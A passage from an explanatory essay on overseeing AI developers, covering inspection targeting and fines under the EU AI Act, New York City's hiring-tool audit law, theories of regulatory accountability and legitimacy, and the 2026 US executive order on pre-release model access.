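Even this figure is too high for most vendors, because the €15 million maximum is for large companies. If the CV tool's vendor is a small company with a turnover of €5 million, its fine is capped at 3% of turnover, or €150,000. Its expected fine is then €2,250, which wouldn't pay for much retraining. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined €300 million, so its expected fine is €4.5 million, which is still tiny for a company of that size.

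Besides fines, companies fear lawsuits, lost customers and an order to stop selling, and many obey the law without weighing the likely penalty. But raising the maximum fine does little if few companies expect an inspection.

Suppose that 200 of the 2,000 systems are faulty. Fifty random inspections would, on average, reach five of them and find the fault in three.

| Arrangement | Inspections a year | Faulty systems inspected | Faults found | Chance of catching a faulty system | Expected fine, if the fine is €15 million |
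|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice, ten inspectors | 50 | 5 | 3 | 1.5% | €225,000 |
| Better access, so inspectors find 90% of faults | 50 | 5 | 4.5 | 2.25% | €337,500 |
| Twenty inspectors | 100 | 10 | 6 | 3% | €450,000 |
| Targeting, so 40% of the systems inspected are faulty | 50 | 20 | 12 | 6% | €900,000 |
| The same targeting, with inspections that take 20 days | 100 | 40 | 24 | 12% | €1.8 million |

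In this example, good targeting achieves twice as much as doubling the staff. Targeting relies mainly on complaints and incident reports. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authority, normally within 15 days of learning about them. Mätzler reports that, for general-purpose models, the AI Office has opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers, and companies that build products on the models. A well-documented complaint can also shorten an inspection by showing the inspector where to look.

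But targeting makes some faults harder to find. Faults such as the CV tool's six-point gap produce no complaints because the people they harm can't see them, so an authority that followed only complaints would never find them. Suppose the authority spends 40 of its 50 inspections on systems that people have complained about and chooses the other ten at random. A fault that produces no complaints now has a 0.5% chance of being inspected and a 0.3% chance of being found, and the expected fine falls from €225,000 to €45,000.

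Whistleblowers can partly fill this gap because employees may know about a fault that customers can't see. An authority could also run cheap tests on many systems, such as sending pairs of invented applications, and save full inspections for those with the worst results.

### More inspections or better-aimed ones?

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reports evidence on this from the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's environmental regulator on its own inspections, alongside their experiment with the same regulator on how auditors are chosen and paid.

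The regulator had too few staff to inspect factories as often as its rules required. The researchers paid for extra inspections and assigned them to randomly chosen plants in a sample of 960. These plants got about twice as many visits as the others. The regulator still decided which plants to cover in its ordinary inspections.

The extra visits led inspectors to cite the chosen plants for violations more than twice as often as the other plants. But the regulator was no more likely to find extreme polluters among the chosen plants or to impose costly penalties on them. These plants complied only slightly more often, and their average pollution did not fall by a statistically significant amount.

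One explanation is that the extra visits went to the wrong plants. Duflo and colleagues estimate that when the regulator chose where to inspect, half of the plants got fewer than one visit a year, while those it expected to be the dirtiest might get ten. In their model, inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as inspections assigned at random.

The other explanation is that inspections without penalties don't deter violations. This regulator reserved closures and power cuts mostly for extreme cases, so a plant moderately over the limit had little to fear from a second or third inspection. In the calculation above, this would be like the authority doubling its inspections but rarely fining the companies it caught.

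The figure of three times comes from a model of how the regulator and the plants behave, so it is less certain than the experiment's direct results. Duflo and colleagues also judged that the regulator had poor information about the plants' pollution, even after years of visiting them. An AI authority that starts in 2027 will have almost no history to guide it. For its first few years, it should probably choose more of its inspections at random, partly to learn which kinds of system tend to be faulty.

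Discretion also makes favouritism easier, because an inspector who chooses where to go can avoid inspecting a friend. Keeping some inspections random limits this and lets the authority check whether its targeting beats chance.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City tried to save on inspectors by making employers hire outside auditors. Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated employment decision tools to get a yearly bias audit, publish a summary of it, and notify candidates that they use such a tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law.

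For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues worked with 155 student investigators to search the websites and job advertisements of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to candidates. They found reports from 18 employers, under 5%, and notices from 13.

Outsiders can't tell whether the other employers were breaking the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if its output is the sole basis for the decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrides other conclusions. The employer makes that judgement and doesn't have to publish it. An employer that uses the CV tool can say that its recruiters treat the ranking as one factor among several, and conclude that it needs no audit. Wright and colleagues call a missing report "null compliance" because it may mean that the employer broke the law, doesn't use such a tool, or decided the law didn't apply.

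The published audits may also overrepresent tools with favourable results. Nearly all of them reported ratios above 0.8, a threshold used as a rule of thumb in American discrimination cases. The ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. The CV tool shortlists 24% of women and 30% of men, so its ratio is exactly 0.8. An employer whose tool scored 0.6 would have a strong reason to decide that the law didn't apply.

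*Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), an audit by the New York State Comptroller, examined how New York City enforces its law on automated hiring tools. The city department responsible relied mainly on complaints and received two in two years, partly because people couldn't get through. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about these tools to the city's helpline, three-quarters never reached the right place. The department had also reviewed 32 companies itself and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 possible cases.

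Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use without an audit counts as a separate violation. A year of unlawful use could therefore cost an employer more than $500,000. But there were only two complaints in two years and the review was weak, so employers had little reason to expect a fine.

Even with outside audits required, a capable public authority still had to find out which employers used such tools and check whether their reasons for skipping an audit were true. The city could have done much of this cheaply by requiring every large employer to state which hiring tools it used and, if it had no audit, why not. The EU's register of exempted systems should partly serve the same purpose.

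### Overlapping mandates

Several authorities can have jurisdiction over the same system. If an independent vendor builds a CV-screening tool on another company's general-purpose model, a national market surveillance authority supervises it. If the model's developer builds the tool, the AI Office generally does. In both cases, a data protection authority can investigate how the tool uses applicants' personal data, and an equality body may pursue any discrimination. For a bank's credit-scoring tool, the financial supervisor normally acts as the market surveillance authority.

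The European Commission supervises ChatGPT under two laws, with a separate team enforcing each. It has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, while the AI Act covers the underlying model. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, summarises an analysis by Lena-Maria Böswald of interface, a think tank. She considers the Digital Services Act the main framework for risks from ChatGPT's design and use, such as those to elections and children. But that law doesn't regulate how developers train models, so the Commission also needs the AI Act. She wants the two teams to connect their risk assessments and use a shared list of risks.

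Overlap between authorities can help because a second authority can act if the first is slow, short of staff or too close to the industry, and may have skills the first lacks. An equality body, for example, probably knows more about discrimination in hiring than a product-safety inspector does. The Act makes some use of this overlap by letting bodies that protect fundamental rights request a high-risk system's documents and, if those are not enough, ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test.

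When several authorities can act on the same case, each may assume that another is dealing with it. They may also duplicate each other's work, which wastes scarce time. If three authorities each spent 40 days examining the same vendor, they would use 120 days in total. A 60-day joint inspection would save 60 days, enough to examine another system and start on a third.

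## What makes an overseer legitimate, and who holds it to account?

An overseer with plenty of staff and strong powers can still favour its political allies, serve the industry it supervises or make bad decisions in secret, so someone has to be able to question it as well as the developer. Companies and the public also need good reasons to accept the overseer's decisions, even those they dislike.

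### Who answers to whom

Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. The forum can be a person, such as a minister, or a body, such as a court. The forum doesn't have to impose the consequences itself. Many ombudsmen can't punish anyone, for example, but parliament can act on what they find.

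This definition excludes merely publishing information or consulting people before a decision, though both are often called accountability. Nobody in particular has to examine published information and respond to it, and people consulted beforehand can't call anyone to account afterwards. A frontier developer that publishes a safety framework is being transparent, but it becomes accountable for the framework if an attorney general can seek a penalty when the developer fails to follow it, as under California's SB 53.

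| Arrangement | Actor | Forum | What the forum can ask | Possible consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer certifies itself | Developer | Its own board before sale; a public authority afterwards | The authority can demand documents and data | Fines or an order to stop selling, if the authority looks |
| Private auditor | Developer | Auditor | Whatever the contract allows | An unfavourable report |
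| | Auditor | The client; sometimes a licensing body or court | The client can ask about anything; the others need legal powers | Loss of the client, the licence or a lawsuit |
| Public authority | Developer | Authority | Whatever its mandate allows | Fines, corrections, withdrawal |
| | Authority | Courts, elected politicians, public audit offices | Whether it acted lawfully, wisely and economically | A court overturns its decision; politicians change its leaders, budget or powers |

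A developer that certifies its own system answers to no outsider before the sale. A private auditor can hold the developer to account, but may itself answer only to the developer that pays it. A licensing body that checks the auditor's work makes the auditor answer to someone else as well.

Only the public authority is ultimately accountable to voters, and the chain of accountability can be long. The EU's AI Office answers to the European Commission, which answers to the European Parliament. Parliament can force the whole Commission to resign, but that takes two-thirds of the votes cast. Forcing a resignation is far too drastic a response to a bad decision about one AI model, so in practice courts and parliamentary questions matter more.

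Bovens gives three reasons for accountability: it lets voters control officials, it prevents abuse of power, and it helps organisations learn from mistakes. These aims can conflict. Judges who overturn an authority's orders protect companies from abuse but limit what elected politicians can do. An agency that has to justify every small choice may become so cautious that it stops learning.

### Three sources of legitimacy

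Political scientists often separate three reasons for accepting an authority's decisions. Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which depends on whether people had a say, from output legitimacy, which depends on whether the results are good. Vivien Schmidt later added throughput legitimacy, which depends on whether the decision-making procedure was fair and open.

For the CV-screening tool, the input question is whether applicants or their representatives helped decide how large a gap between men and women is acceptable. The procedural question is whether the checker published its method, heard both sides, gave reasons and allowed an appeal. The output question is whether the tool now turns away fewer qualified women.

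A rough scoring of the three arrangements might look like this:

| Arrangement | Who had a say | Fair and open procedure | Good results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer certifies itself | Weak: lawmakers set broad rules, but the developer interprets them alone | Weak: the reasoning stays in the developer's files | Mixed: insiders find many faults but report few |
| Private auditor | Weak: the client usually picks the auditor and the scope | Medium, if the auditor publishes its methods and conflicts of interest | Mixed: Gujarat's auditors filed false readings until their incentives changed |
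| Public authority | Fairly strong: an elected legislature sets its mandate | Strong, if it must give reasons and companies can appeal | Mixed: New York City's department missed most of the possible violations it reviewed |

No arrangement clearly produces the best results. The public authority does better on the other two criteria, but only because of features the law must provide, such as a published mandate and a right to appeal its decisions. Without them, it could score below a careful private auditor.

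Good results can partly make up for the public having little say over an institution. Many people accept an independent central bank they can't vote out, as long as prices stay stable. Overseers of frontier models have fewer clear results to point to, so their legitimacy depends more on a fair and open procedure.

### Distance from politicians and from industry

Governments often make regulators more independent of ministers by giving the regulators' leaders fixed terms and barring ministers from deciding individual cases. A minister might want to get a national company's model on the market before an election, or to punish a company whose chief executive has criticised the government. An official whom the minister can't dismiss is freer to refuse to help with either.

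The drawback of independence is that voters can't easily remove a regulator whose choices they dislike, and some of those choices are political. Experts can establish that the CV tool has a six-point gap, but their expertise can't determine how large a gap society should tolerate. A sensible division is for elected lawmakers to set the limit and independent officials to decide whether a given tool exceeds it.

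The EU has left much of the first task to standards committees. *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act* (Berendt, Danos and colleagues, 2025), a paper for Germany's Weizenbaum Institute, objects that large companies dominate these committees. Groups that represent consumers or workers at European level can comment but can't vote, and neither the European Parliament nor the member states can veto a standard the Commission has requested.

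The AI Office, which oversees frontier models in the EU, is part of the Commission, a political body that also wants to promote Europe's AI industry. This makes the office easier for politicians to direct, but also easier to restrain if a tough decision would upset a trading partner or a favoured company.

Overseers face a similar choice about how much distance to keep from industry. A regulator needs people who know how developers work, and most of them have worked for a developer or could. But the economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries tend to acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. An overseer can be captured in this way without bribery if its staff rely on the companies for information, hope to work for them later, or gradually come to see risks as the companies do.

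Capture is also hard to prove. If the AI Office let a developer off with a warning, the Office might be captured, lack evidence, or be right. Published reasons help outsiders tell these apart. Critics with enough money and expertise to challenge the companies' account also help, because the regulator then hears more than one side.

### Audiences that want incompatible things

*Constructing and contesting legitimacy and accountability in polycentric regulatory regimes* (Black, 2008) treats a regulator as legitimate if the people it governs, and those on whose behalf it acts, accept its right to govern. People can accept that right without good reason. For example, they can trust a weak auditor because it has a famous name.

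People accept a regulator for different reasons. Some think it serves their interests, some approve of its aims or methods, and others can't imagine an alternative. They therefore make demands that no regulator can meet all at once. In one of Black's examples, regulated companies want technical experts or their own representatives to make decisions, while campaigners and governments want a body that represents a wider public. Demands for fair hearings also conflict with demands for speed.

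Suppose a new AI oversight body has nine board seats. Frontier developers would trust it most if at least five members had built large models. Groups that represent job applicants would want a majority who understand how automated rejection affects people. The board can't meet both demands unless at least one member fits both descriptions.

An overseer can manage conflicting demands by giving each interest group a formal share of power. The Forest Stewardship Council, which sets standards for certified timber, divides its members into social, environmental and economic chambers and balances their voting power. Trying to please each critic in turn can leave an overseer with little legitimacy from anyone. Black cites an argument that this happened to ICANN, the manager of internet domain names, as it kept changing its membership and procedures in response to different demands.

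An organization can also lose one group's trust by gaining another's. Charities that adopt financial audits and similar controls can become more acceptable to governments but more distant from the communities they serve. METR could face this problem now that its researchers have employee-level access at Anthropic. The access should make METR's findings better informed, but it may also make some of Anthropic's critics trust METR less.

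### The United States in 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that called for a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that nothing in the relevant section authorised a mandatory licence for releasing AI models. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had already been offering their models to the federal testing centre CAISI for voluntary testing since 2024.

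Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, but its effect was wider because Anthropic withdrew both models from the public until 1 July. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners and said the government had asked it to. According to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a wide launch.

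The White House said it had finished its AI framework by 1 August. It would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using them, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, asked for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September.

The government released 132 pages that month, but Marcus wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) that these revealed the framework only "very partly". On 30 October it withheld another 30 records in full, as Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports. One was the seven-page framework itself. The government cited exemptions for classified information, information protected by other laws, and internal deliberations. The Information's *Trump Administration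 Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government withheld key documents despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

### The security case for discretion

There are serious arguments for letting the government act quickly and quietly. In April, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had advanced hacking abilities. If such a model is dangerous, attackers could misuse it within days of its release, while Congress might need years to pass a law. Nobody can write precise rules for abilities that no model has yet shown. Officials may also rely on secret intelligence about who would misuse a model. Publishing the exact tests could help attackers find gaps in them and help developers train their models to pass them.

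Even some critics accept part of this. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, says the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model and its action against Mythos may have been legitimate. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, praises the order's plan for a government benchmark to measure when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. It presents this as a sturdier basis for reviewing models than President Joe Biden's 2023 order provided.

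These arguments justify keeping test questions and intelligence secret, but they are much weaker reasons for hiding which models the framework covers, who decides and under what legal authority, and how a company can appeal. The government says it can't separate anything releasable from the withheld records. Outsiders can't check that claim, but a judge could read the seven pages in private and decide whether it is true.

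### The objections

One objection to the order is that the president may lack the authority for it. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, argues that the order rests on broad executive discretion and is an attempt to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability. A compulsory permit system would need a law from Congress, and the order doesn't cite one.

Critics on both the left and the right also doubt that the framework is voluntary. *What Should Be Done* (2026), published by the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, calls the order a de facto involuntary licensing regime, citing the restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6 as evidence. A developer that has seen the government force a competitor's models off the market will find it hard to refuse a request.

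Favouritism is also easier when officials can make decisions in secret. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving the Republican Party early access to a powerful model before an election, as a "trusted partner", while denying it to the Democrats. It gives no evidence that anything like this has happened. But the Defense Department had been in a legal and political fight with Anthropic since February, and had tried to designate the company a supply chain risk. Without published reasons, outsiders can't tell whether the export controls were retaliation, a response to danger, or some of both.

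The secrecy doesn't affect all companies equally. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the companies that have read the rules are the big ones, and that the government largely left open-source developers out of the preview. This raises a common worry about capture, in which industry controls the overseer. But capture doesn't fully explain what happened, since one of the largest developers lost access to its market for almost three weeks. The greater danger may be that companies depend on staying in the overseer's favour.

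Others question whether the officials had the skills for the job. PYMNTS quotes Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, who said the administration had done no preparatory work and hired no suitable experts, and called the result "opaque, almost vibes-based". Khan is not a neutral judge, but the administration could answer his criticism by publishing its criteria.

Allied governments have a stake too. One unanswered question in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) is whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the UK AI Security Institute could lose access that it has only by consent.

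The American arrangement has some input legitimacy because voters elected the president, though Congress never approved it. It has very little procedural legitimacy. Whether its results make it legitimate is unknown, because nobody outside the government can say whether withdrawing the models prevented any attacks.

The arrangement lacks what Bovens calls a forum, a body that can question the officials. Congress could be one, and several senators have written to the administration asking for information. A court could be another, but the records lawsuit concerns only whether the public may see the documents, not whether the government used its power properly. A company with a grievance might also hesitate to sue officials who will review its next model.

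The Center for American Progress wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with compulsory disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a right for Congress to override the decision. This seems the best way to reconcile speed with accountability. Officials could act at once but would have to justify the restriction within, say, two weeks. The hearing would be closed if the evidence were secret, and officials could publish their reasons once the danger had passed.

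### The people an AI system affects

The woman the CV tool ranked sixtieth has little influence over anyone who checks the tool. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than people.

The AI Act does little to involve the people affected by high-risk AI systems. It requires public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of certain credit and insurance tools to assess how a high-risk system could affect people's rights before using it. Berendt and colleagues point out that these organisations must list the groups who could be harmed but don't have to talk to them. A private employer that uses an AI tool to screen CVs generally doesn't have to do the assessment at all.

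In a participatory audit, the people a system affects help decide what the auditor examines. Sasha Costanza-Chock, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini recommended in *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022) that audits directly involve those most likely to be harmed. An auditor of the CV tool might pay a dozen rejected applicants to take part. If one had spent three years caring for a parent, the auditor could add similar career gaps to its test applications to measure the size of any problem.

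But a dozen people can't represent every applicant, and a vendor that selects them may choose the least critical. Participation counts as accountability in Bovens's sense only if the participants can judge the result and someone has to respond. An auditor could partly meet these conditions by publishing the participants' conclusions beside its own and asking the vendor to reply in writing.

Under the Act, anyone with grounds to think a company has broken the rules can complain to the market surveillance authority. Someone harmed by a decision based on a listed high-risk system can often also ask the organisation that used it to explain the system's role in the decision. Berendt and colleagues want public funding for ombudsperson offices and for groups that collect cases, because a group with hundreds of cases can notice a pattern that a single rejected applicant can't.

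Another proposal is a central register of audit results, open to authorities, affected people and, where appropriate, the public. Journalists and researchers could use it to decide which systems to investigate. Outsiders have uncovered serious harms that internal checks had not disclosed, as reporters did when they examined the system Rotterdam used to detect welfare fraud.

Berendt and colleagues go further and want compulsory outside audits for all high-risk systems. Two of the nine authors work for a German testing company that could gain business from these audits, though it is not the one that certified PIP's breast implants. The paper's proposals for registers and complaints are more persuasive, because they would help people whom current checks miss and wouldn't depend on a large supply of competent auditors.

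Involving the people at risk is harder for frontier models, because a cyberattack or a dangerous virus could affect almost anyone. No panel of applicants or patients can represent them all. Elected legislatures probably come closest, which is another reason to involve them in setting the limits.

### One overseer or several?

Whoever decides which frontier models the public may use has a great deal of power, and a single company or government office could abuse it. Bovens traces the classic remedy to thinkers such as Locke and Montesquieu, who wanted other institutions to be strong enough to check a ruler. If a government pressed its own testers to approve a favoured company's model, a private evaluator, a foreign institute or a court might still object.

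California's SB 53 relies on companies to design their own safety practices but gives public bodies powers to verify what the companies claim (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, *Trust but Verify*, 2026). The law has already inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois.

The main objection to dividing oversight is that everyone can blame someone else. Suppose the CV tool has rejected thousands of qualified women. The vendor says it followed the European standard. The committee says nobody had to use its standard. The employer says it relied on the CE mark, and the authority says it received no complaints. All of them may be telling the truth. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. Black adds that it is hard to hold rule-writers to account for poor enforcement, or enforcers to account for rules they didn't write.

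Lawmakers can reduce this problem without handing everything to one overseer. Bovens describes several ways to assign responsibility, including holding the whole organisation or its head to account, or judging each person by what they did. AI law could keep the provider answerable for harm no matter who else approved the system. One authority could lead each case, and each checker could have a written task that others can judge it against.

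The right balance between a clear lead authority and several institutions that can object probably depends on the system. A CV-screening tool is unlikely to help anyone seize power. The greater danger is that many small harms go unanswered, so a clear lead authority matters most. With frontier models, a captured or politicised overseer could do damage that is hard to reverse, so it is better to have several institutions that can object, even if this causes some confusion about who is to blame.
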